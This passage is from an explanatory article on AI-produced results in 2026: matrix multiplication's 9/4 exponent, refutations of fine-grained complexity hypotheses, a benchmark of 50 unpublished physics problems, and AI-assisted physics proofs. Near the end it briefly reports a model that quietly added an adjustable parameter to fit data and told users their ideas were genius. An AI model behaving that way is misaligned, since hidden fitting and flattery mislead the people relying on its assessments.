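- The powers of z between the two parts are unused. Pass adds a small multiple of one more polynomial to the inputs so that part of its product with A lands in this gap. We then get c + 1 full products and part of another from c multiplications.
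- Use the trick in many variables at once, which multiplies the gain, and turn the result into a scheme like Strassen's for large blocks.

With enough variables, c = 10 already gives an exponent of about 2.367, slightly better than the August record. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

Other people explained the result almost as quickly. Shpilka (2026) had a version of *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* three weeks after the release. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the theorem from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) did the same on 9 November in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*.

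On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. The best earlier lower limits were constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², so ω could still have been 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If some method beat 9/4, we could use it repeatedly to shrink a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separate theorem allows.

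The paper also gives a minimum for each matrix size. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for n = 10,000. Lean has checked the exponent but not this more detailed bound.

Many specialists had expected the answer to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled colleagues expressing extreme confidence in it over the decades. He had been sceptical but had no strong argument for a larger number. He was more shocked that an AI could prove any lower limit above 2, because he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Bill Gasarch had thought 2.25 was neat enough to be the true answer, and would have begun to believe it if nobody improved on it for 35 days. He wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound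 on Matrix Mult* (2026), "It never occurred to me that 2.25 would be *proven optimal*."

The theorem explains why nobody reached 2. Maier suggests that it also explains why decades of methods stalled near 2.37, but that is well above 2.25, so those methods had limits of their own. The techniques used to prove the lower limit may matter more than the limit itself. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found another result in the proof that OpenAI had not noticed. When a circuit of simple on–off switches checks whether all the items in a list are different, the number of switches must grow faster than the length of the list. Earlier limits for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the length.

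### What a large constant does

For n = 10,000, the exponents give these step counts if we ignore everything else:

| Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary method) | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | about 170,000,000,000 |
| 2.25 (the new limit) | 1,000,000,000 |

The apparent thousandfold gain in the last line ignores a constant factor. An exponent describes only how the work grows, and the actual number of steps is some constant C times n^2.25. If C is 1,000, the new method takes a trillion steps at n = 10,000, the same as the ordinary one. In general, it is faster only when n is larger than C^(4/3). If C were one million, the matrices would need more than 100 million rows. At that size, each would have about 10¹⁶ entries and fill about 80,000 terabytes.

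Nobody knows how large matrices must be before the new method becomes faster than existing ones. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's original argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass's construction is explicit, but he describes its constants as enormous and calls it "galactic", computer scientists' term for a method that would be faster only at absurdly large sizes. One reason is that an exponent near 2.25 requires both a large c and many variables. With c = 100 and ten variables, a single step involves 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, polynomial products.

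Strassen's method was much easier to put into use. It replaces one block multiplication with 14 extra block additions, so if we count only arithmetic, a single round saves operations from n = 16. Richard Brent ran it at Stanford in 1970 and found it faster than the ordinary method from about n = 110. But it needs extra memory and can produce larger rounding errors, and it took nearly 20 years to reach ordinary users of big computers. In the late 1980s David Bailey demonstrated clear gains on a Cray-2 supercomputer, and IBM included the method in a software library for its large machines. Most software still uses the n³ method by default, and the methods with exponents near 2.37 have never come into practical use.

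### Three numbers and all the shortest routes

Theorists also study problems for which they had long failed to improve the obvious method. One is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0. For −8, −3, 2, 6 and 11 the answer is yes, because −8 + 2 + 6 = 0. We can sort the list and then, for each number, search for a pair that brings the total to 0 by moving inwards from the two ends. This takes about n² steps. Another is all-pairs shortest paths, in which we know the lengths of the direct roads between n towns and want the shortest distance between every pair of towns. The classical methods take about n³ steps.

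For decades, researchers had improved these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, so they assumed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3 by any fixed amount. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions for whole numbers of reasonable size, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

For a billion numbers, n² divided by n^1.9992 is n^0.0008, or about 1.017, so the new method would save 1.6% of the steps even with no hidden constant. For shortest paths between a million towns, the saving is 0.7%. Halving the number of steps would require about 10³⁷⁶ numbers or 10⁶⁰² towns, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. The older improvements, by powers of log n, save far more in theory, since the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30.

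The algorithm works on a different problem, which can be pictured with two large groups of people and a small number of clubs. Given a list of pairs, each with one person from each group, the task is to count the clubs each pair shares. We could compare memberships pair by pair, or multiply two long, thin matrices to get the answer for every possible pair, including those not on the list. The new algorithm starts from a method for thin matrices that Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out steps that contribute only to unwanted answers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this with other matrix methods and failed. Claude found a version that works, which they then simplified and strengthened. Claude checked the main results in Lean, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

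Researchers already knew how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into the club problem. These translations, called reductions, were originally meant to show that the club problem is hard. If 3SUM has no fast algorithm, then neither does the club problem, because a fast algorithm for clubs would give one for 3SUM. But a reduction is also an algorithm, so once someone solved the club problem faster, everything that reduces to it got faster too. One example is tree edit distance, the least editing needed to turn one branching structure into another, which biologists use to compare RNA molecules. Alman and Vassilevska Williams therefore call the refutation "a great success" for their field, which works mainly on reductions.

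This is a fair description of the reductions, which are all still correct, but it is less comforting for someone who relied on the pessimistic conclusion. Deciding whether three of n points lie on one line is "3SUM-hard", because we can turn 3SUM into it. That used to be a reason to stop looking for a method much faster than n². The known reduction doesn't go the other way, so the new algorithm doesn't automatically speed up the line problem. Solving the line problem faster than n^1.9992 would still break the new record for 3SUM, but this now only suggests that such a method may be hard to find.

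### The exponential time hypothesis

Even more theorems relied on the assumption that was disproved later in October, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition mentions at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Better methods had reduced this to about 2^(0.39n). ETH is the hypothesis that there is a constant c above 0 such that no method works in about 2^(cn) steps. If it were true, people could keep lowering the 0.39, but could not get it arbitrarily close to zero.

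On 26 October OpenAI announced a method that refutes this. The next day Anthropic released another, found by Claude and formalized in Lean (Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026)). Its running time is 2 to a power that grows like n log log n/√(log n). The fraction log log n/√(log n) takes the place of c and shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant in front and use base-2 logarithms, it is still 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

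The real constants make this much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best version tries every choice, and so saves no time, unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) studied algorithms of Anthropic's type and estimated that, whatever their constants, none can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The programs that engineers use to check computer chips will work as before, often solving puzzles with millions of variables because those puzzles have exploitable structure. The refutation doesn't threaten encryption either, because on any input that fits in a computer, OpenAI's method is the same exhaustive search that attackers could already try.

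It also does not settle P versus NP. The new running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of n, and P = NP would require an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time bounded by such a power.

### Theorems that lost their premise

A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, no fast method exists for this problem" is still correct, but it no longer tells us anything about the problem. ETH was refuted a few weeks before the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, which made the theorems that had assumed the Riemann hypothesis unconditional. Szeider points out that every result based on the strong exponential time hypothesis now has a false premise too, because that hypothesis implies ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of lower bounds based on ETH in the hundreds, if not thousands, and cites a WIRED headline that called decades of research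 "irrelevant".

They consider that an exaggeration, because an older and weaker assumption can support most of the same work. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the satisfiability hypothesis, which rules out solving such puzzles in time 2 to the power L^(1−ε), where L is the length of the input and ε is any fixed positive number. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n log log n/√(log n) eventually exceeds every power n^(1−ε). Brunner and colleagues proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a weakened form of ETH that several people had proposed that autumn. They also gave a general rule for converting old results. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT puzzle of size s into another problem of size about s^b, then under the hypothesis no method solves that problem in time 2 to the power L^(1/b−ε).

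One example is the problem of deciding whether a map of n towns, whose roads never cross, has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Reducing 3-SAT to this problem roughly squares the size, so b is 2. Under ETH, the running time had to grow at least as fast as 2^(c√n) for some constant c. Under the older hypothesis, we can rule out only running times of 2^(n^(1/2−ε)). If we take both expressions literally, with 10,000 towns, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to about 2⁹¹, so the problem still looks hopeless for large maps.

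The repair loses results that depend on a logarithm in the exponent. Suppose we have k rows of k people and want to choose one person from each row so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. Trying all the choices takes kᵏ attempts, and ETH implied that nobody could do fundamentally better. The satisfiability hypothesis doesn't rule out a method that takes only 2ᵏ steps. For k = 100, kᵏ is 10²⁰⁰ and 2ᵏ is about 10³⁰. Szeider has proposed separately assuming that this problem is hard, so that theorists can keep the stronger results that depend on that assumption.

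Some of the old conclusions were false. In cluster editing, we add or remove at most k links to split a network into separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Researchers had shown that, under ETH, the time must grow exponentially with k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives a method whose time grows more slowly. The method needed a new argument, because the known ways of turning this problem into 3-SAT produced puzzles too large for the new algorithm to help.

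*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the new 3-SAT methods carry over directly to vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few junctions as possible so that every street has a chosen junction at one or both ends. They don't obviously carry over if the chosen junctions must also be connected. A natural way to express that condition uses about n log n variables for n junctions, which makes the new running time no better than trying every choice of junctions.

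Theorists can also base running-time limits on a different assumption. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses one that ETH implied but that may well be true without it. Roughly, the assumption is that any algorithm for finding k people who all know one another in a crowd of n has a running time in which the power of n grows with k.

These replacements are also unproved, and the main evidence for them is that people have failed to find faster methods. That kind of evidence turned out to be misleading three times in October. Refuting the satisfiability hypothesis would require a much larger improvement than the ones AI found in 2026, but Brunner and colleagues have listed weaker hypotheses to use if it fails.

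## Fifty unpublished physics problems: why solving them has not yet changed physics

The proofs of October and November changed what mathematicians and computer scientists could assume. In the same months, AI systems became extremely good at calculation in theoretical physics but made no major discovery there. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 50 research-level problems with unpublished answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for less than $3 each.

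### How the test worked

The test began around May 2026, when Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Raju wanted unpublished problems because language models are trained on most of the public internet, so a model that answers a published problem may be reproducing a solution from its training data.

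He and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind recruited other physicists, and 32 people contributed problems. They asked for problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors used results from their private notes, but more often they changed a calculation from one of their recent papers enough to give a new answer. A leading expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and someone from a neighbouring specialty much longer.

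People can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, so the organizers gave a value for every quantity and asked for numbers instead. Each model worked alone from a single prompt. It could write and run programs, and had eight hours for most problems. The organizers ran the full set once with web search and once without:

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
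| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 50 attempts with web search cost $116.28 in total. Each model had only one run, so the gap between the top two could be due to chance. A score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%.

The models did about as well without web access, although many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues concluded that the models had memorized large parts of the physics literature. A test with published answers would therefore have proved little. Answers to the unpublished problems could still have leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve them.

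### One problem worked through

One of the easier problems is about how large a sample a biologist needs to detect a microbe. The microbe's numbers fluctuate at random, and crowding slows its growth. The slowing is proportional to the number of microbes in one model of the population, and to the square of that number in the other. Both populations have an average abundance of 1 and a variance of 1, in suitable units. How much larger must a sample from the second population be to have a 95% chance of containing at least one cell?

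- Find how often each population has a given abundance x. For the first, the frequency is proportional to e^(−x). For the second, it is proportional to x^(−0.41) × e^(−0.147x²). The second population spends about 11% of its time below a twentieth of its average, compared with 5% for the first.
- A sample of volume V contains Vx cells on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−Vx).
- Average this chance over all the abundances. For the first population the average is 1/(1 + V), which is 5% when V is 19. For the second, a computer finds that V has to be about 61.
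- Divide 61 by 19. The second sample must be about 3.2 times as large.

If the population never changed, a volume of 3 would be enough, so the fluctuations matter a lot. But every step uses a standard method, and all five models solved the problem both with and without web access.

A harder problem is to calculate the Page time of a certain black hole, a turning point in how information leaves it. Solving it requires finding an earlier paper about a five-dimensional version, converting its equations to four dimensions, and solving them numerically near points where they break down. Raju co-wrote the earlier paper and still needed about a day. Astra and Claude solved the problem, but Gemini and GLM, which had the paper, used its five-dimensional formulas without converting them to four dimensions.

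### Errors in the answer key

In September Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. Astra later scored nearly 90% on the completed set, though the set had changed in between, so the two figures are only a rough measure of progress. The organizers showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently missed and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked and corrected their work, which raised Astra's score to 98% without any change to the model.

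Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin made one of the mistakes, and now has Astra check one of his old papers every day. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans. That doesn't mean nearly every paper contains a serious error. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) points out that a model asked to look for faults will always find something to mention.

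Wrong answers had distorted other tests too. In September, Sous (2026) noted in *Is Physics Dead?* that the best models scored only about 32% on CritPt, a well-known set of research-level physics problems. This seemed to show that physics was still beyond them. He and his co-authors then had physicists at Yale University check such tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that leading tests were broken and that the models were already close to the maximum score.

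In the problem Astra missed, the solver is shown a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it, using at most five terms and no derivative above the first. The contributor's equation contains derivatives of order 1/5 and 1/3, which are operations partway between leaving a function alone and taking its rate of change. It also depends on the function's value one unit of time earlier. Few people would call this an ordinary differential equation, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the problem may seem unfair. They kept it because physicists sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions to explain imprecise data. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed both fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not search thoroughly enough to find the numbers.

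### Why no breakthrough followed

Even solving all 50 problems could not have changed physics, because the organizers had told contributors to publish important results instead of donating them. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank", meaning that they extend an existing result with known techniques. A person who solved all of them would have had material for some minor papers.

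Chandra and colleagues also point out that calculation comes late in research. Physicists first have to build a theory, choose a question about it, and turn that question into something they can calculate. Sous gives the example of Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher, who wanted to understand phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. The calculation is very hard in three dimensions but easy in four. They treated the number of dimensions as 4 − ε, worked out corrections for small ε, and then set ε to 1. For the simplest kind of magnet, the first correction moves one important exponent from 0.5 to 0.583, closer to the true value of about 0.630. The calculation is short once someone has thought of letting the number of dimensions vary.

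In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at this part of the work. A good researcher who finds a problem too hard will switch to a simpler one that is just as interesting, but agents seldom do this well. When asked to propose new problems, they concentrate on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues couldn't measure either weakness and say that other researchers may have had different experiences, so these explanations are much less certain than the test scores.

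Some evidence suggests that unsolved problems are much harder for the same model. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gave AI systems 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and Astra scored highest, at 14%. This figure is rough because other AI models judged the answers without reference solutions. If it is roughly right, Astra solved about 11 or 12 problems that nobody had solved before, which suggests that it did more than repeat known techniques.

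### A relation in the theory of jamming

Some open questions in physics are precise enough to need only a calculation or a proof, and AI has begun to settle these. One of them came from the theory of jamming. If we pack marbles tightly enough, they lock together and become rigid. Many neighbouring marbles then almost touch, and some that do touch press on each other very weakly. The frequency of small gaps of size x is proportional to x^(−α), so smaller gaps are more common. The frequency of contacts with a weak force f is proportional to f^θ, so weaker contacts are rarer.

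In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues calculated these exponents for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, where the theory is simpler. They found α = 0.41269 and θ = 0.42311. Two other numbers in their equations, a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787, added up to 1 within the precision of their calculation, but they could not prove that the sum was exactly 1.

The sum matters because it implies that α = 1/(2 + θ), and 1/2.42311 is 0.41269. Matthieu Wyart and his collaborators had derived the same formula by assuming that a jammed packing is only just stable. A proof would show that the two theories really agree.

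Parisi, who had shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, had the idea of asking an AI. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* explains that the problem suited a machine because it had a clear conjecture and a known numerical answer. The two physicists supplied the equations and first had Claude write a program to check the sum more precisely. They asked for a proof only at the end of a 40-prompt conversation. Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, write that Claude "essentially derived the proof by itself". They checked the proof and pointed out inconsistencies, which Claude corrected. They also removed passages they found obscure and unnecessary.

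Claude multiplied one of the equations by a well-chosen function and integrated. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

where c is another exponent and D, N and K are integrals. The 2014 theory already implied that D = 2N, so the left side is zero. Since K is positive, a + b must equal 1. Parisi and Zamponi hadn't tried this approach. They had been looking for a deep, hidden relationship between two of the functions in the theory, and the simpler route was hard to see because of all the cancellations.

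The proof changed none of the theory's predictions, including the exponents, but it explained a numerical coincidence and connected two ideas of stability that physicists had developed separately. Parisi and Zamponi assumed that the theory's main equations have the expected solution, which nobody has rigorously proved. They also still don't know whether the structure of their theory can be derived from Wyart's idea. The work may have had a larger effect on their opinion of AI. According to *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* (Skuse, 2026), the experience "significantly shifted" Zamponi's view of what these models can do in theoretical physics.

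### What physicists expect to do

Many physicists now use AI for long calculations. Emre Onur Kahya of Istanbul Technical University said in October that Claude had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Juan Maldacena, one of the most influential living theorists, told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI for some calculations and to search the literature.

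Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studies black holes and quantum gravity, does not regret that the old way of working is ending. In his field most of the effort goes into deciding what to do, and he says that by the time he can start calculating, he may have finished 95% of the work. Raju and his co-authors have a similar hope. Chandra and colleagues suggest that physicists, who have long told one another to "shut up and calculate", may now need to "stop and think".

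Matthew Schwartz of Harvard University expects this arrangement to be brief. In the spring he said that an important skill would be taste, a sense for which problems are interesting, according to APS News (2026). By October he was running 20 AI sessions at once, each working on a different problem with 10 to 20 agents. He predicted that by the next summer AI would take most of the creative steps and write whole papers alone, and that a year later people would no longer understand what it was doing. In a talk reported by Physics World, he also suggested that people may be as incapable of grasping a theory of everything as cats are of learning chess. In that talk he used a model's number of parameters to represent its intelligence, which is a crude measure. His forecast for next summer is easy to test by checking whether an AI has chosen a problem that other physicists then take up.

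Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports how the interviewed physicists answered when asked whether they would give up human physics for the answer to quantum gravity. Schwartz would accept. Harlow would refuse, and said he probably wouldn't even read the result and would find a bar where he could play the piano. Maldacena doesn't mind who creates the knowledge as long as people can still understand it.

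They were more worried about students. Karch thinks that people learn the concepts of physics by doing many mechanical problems, and he doesn't see how beginners can skip that stage. Until recently, some of the 50 problems would have made good first projects for a new researcher. Chandra and colleagues say that supervisors should now set them only as exercises, since an agent can produce the result for a few dollars. Raju has stopped taking on doctoral students until he has a better idea of what they will face. Some students earn $80 to $100 an hour writing problems to train AI models, but Karch pointed out that this work is not a career and comes without health insurance.

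The supervisors could still ask students to do calculations by hand, as schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. But a calculation used to give a student both practice and something to publish. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with starter problems, and neither field has found a replacement.

### Testing a theory of quantum gravity

Scott Aaronson told Kagan-Kans that some physicists he knows think physics is only 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. That is plausible for problems with checkable answers. An AI model can practise on millions of proofs because Lean can check which ones work. Harlow pointed out that no similar check exists for a theory of quantum gravity. Lean could confirm that a theory's predictions follow from its assumptions, but only observations can show whether those assumptions hold in nature.

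Karch says that physicists have enough ideas but too few experiments. One example is quantum gravity, a theory that would combine Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. The two conflict in extreme conditions such as those inside a black hole. Observing the effects of quantum gravity directly in a collider would take about 10¹⁵ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. With magnets of the same strength, a ring's radius grows in proportion to the energy, so the collider's radius would have to increase from about 4.3 km to about 450 light-years. String theory, the best-known candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, allows something like 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes, and nobody knows whether ours is among them.

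AI has made progress on narrower questions about gravity. On 17 November Anthropic announced that Claude had answered two precise questions about imaginary universes. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that in one such universe, hot gas suddenly gives way to a black hole at a critical temperature. Physicists can study the same change in a matching quantum theory without gravity, but nobody had finished the long calculation needed to tell whether it is also sudden there. Several copies of Claude did each step independently, compared results, and found that it is sudden in that theory too. Claude also found the exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space, using a method from the study of sphere packing, and Lean checked that result.

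A more ambitious paper got a very different reaction. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford University who also works for OpenAI, proposed a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. He had worked out several of its calculations and proofs with Astra over months. Some people online announced that AI had found the theory of everything. Physicists who read the paper objected that it postpones or assumes the hardest steps, such as proving that the theory has the symmetries of Einstein's. They can't ask for a Lean version, as they could with a disputed mathematical proof, so experts have to argue over each assumption. Even if they all came to accept the theory as consistent, they would not know whether it is true.

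But existing measurements can sometimes test a new theory. Einstein could test his equations in 1915 without a new instrument because astronomers had already measured the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit. Physicists have many unexplained measurements today, including the masses of the quarks and the amount of dark matter. A theory of quantum gravity that correctly predicted several of these numbers would convince many people without a giant collider, but it would have to do so without adjustable constants, as Einstein's formula did. Huxiu describes users of an online forum who found that a model asked to test their ideas added an adjustable number without mentioning it, matched the data suspiciously well and produced replies calling the idea genius.

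### Trying unlikely ideas

Faster calculation could still lead to discoveries by changing which ideas physicists try. An idea with a 1% chance of success rarely justifies a year of a physicist's work, but it may well justify 10 hours of computer time. Maldacena said that a growing number of physicists find AI helpful with "calculations that in the past were maybe too long". A researcher could test a hundred unlikely ideas and keep the one that works, instead of guessing in advance which one to spend a year on.

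The strength of this argument depends on how much of a project is calculation. If it is 5%, as Harlow estimates, making calculation instant shortens the project by only 5%. If it is 80%, as it may be for someone computing particle collisions, the project becomes five times faster. But Harlow spends the other 95% thinking partly because calculation is slow, and people choose carefully what to try when each attempt takes months. Some of that thinking may be unnecessary once a failed attempt takes little time.

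String theorists have already tried this on a large scale. David Marsh of King's College London said that his group's computational approach had tested string theory rigorously across millions of models, while earlier studies had tested only a few. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a longtime critic of string theory, quoted the announcement in *HEP-TH and AI* as an example of AI-assisted hype and asked his readers for serious examples. Even a million models are a tiny fraction of 10⁵⁰⁰, so ruling them out gives little information about the rest unless all the models share some feature.

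### What the number of papers shows

Theorists are writing more papers. From January to October 2026, the preprint server arXiv received about 30% more papers in high-energy theory than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, the number had never grown by more than 8% in a year.

Such counts can easily mislead, as an earlier one did. In February Woit reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…* that submissions had risen 53%, from 780 in December 2024 to 1,192 in December 2025. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, had Claude repeat the search and noticed that Woit had counted papers by the date of their latest version. A 2024 paper revised in December 2025 therefore counted as new, which inflated the counts for recent months and lowered them for older ones. Woit acknowledged the mistake and wrote that the expected flood was "not here yet". In August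 he counted again by the date of first submission, according to Not Even Wrong's *HEP-TH and AI*.

The later increase is too large to dismiss, but we can't tell from it how many of the papers AI helped to write, or how many are correct or useful. Schwartz thinks many are badly written but the science in them is probably sound. Aaronson compared them to an endless buffet, where even excellent food is no use to someone who is already full. According to a count reported by Huxiu, the number of papers about unified theories on Zenodo, a repository that accepts almost anything, has grown more than 300-fold in two years, and no such theory has won acceptance.

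The count also leaves out some of the most useful work. If a physicist uses 10 hours of computing to test an idea, finds that it fails and drops it, no paper appears. There is usually no paper either when Astra finds a small error in an old calculation but the conclusion still holds.
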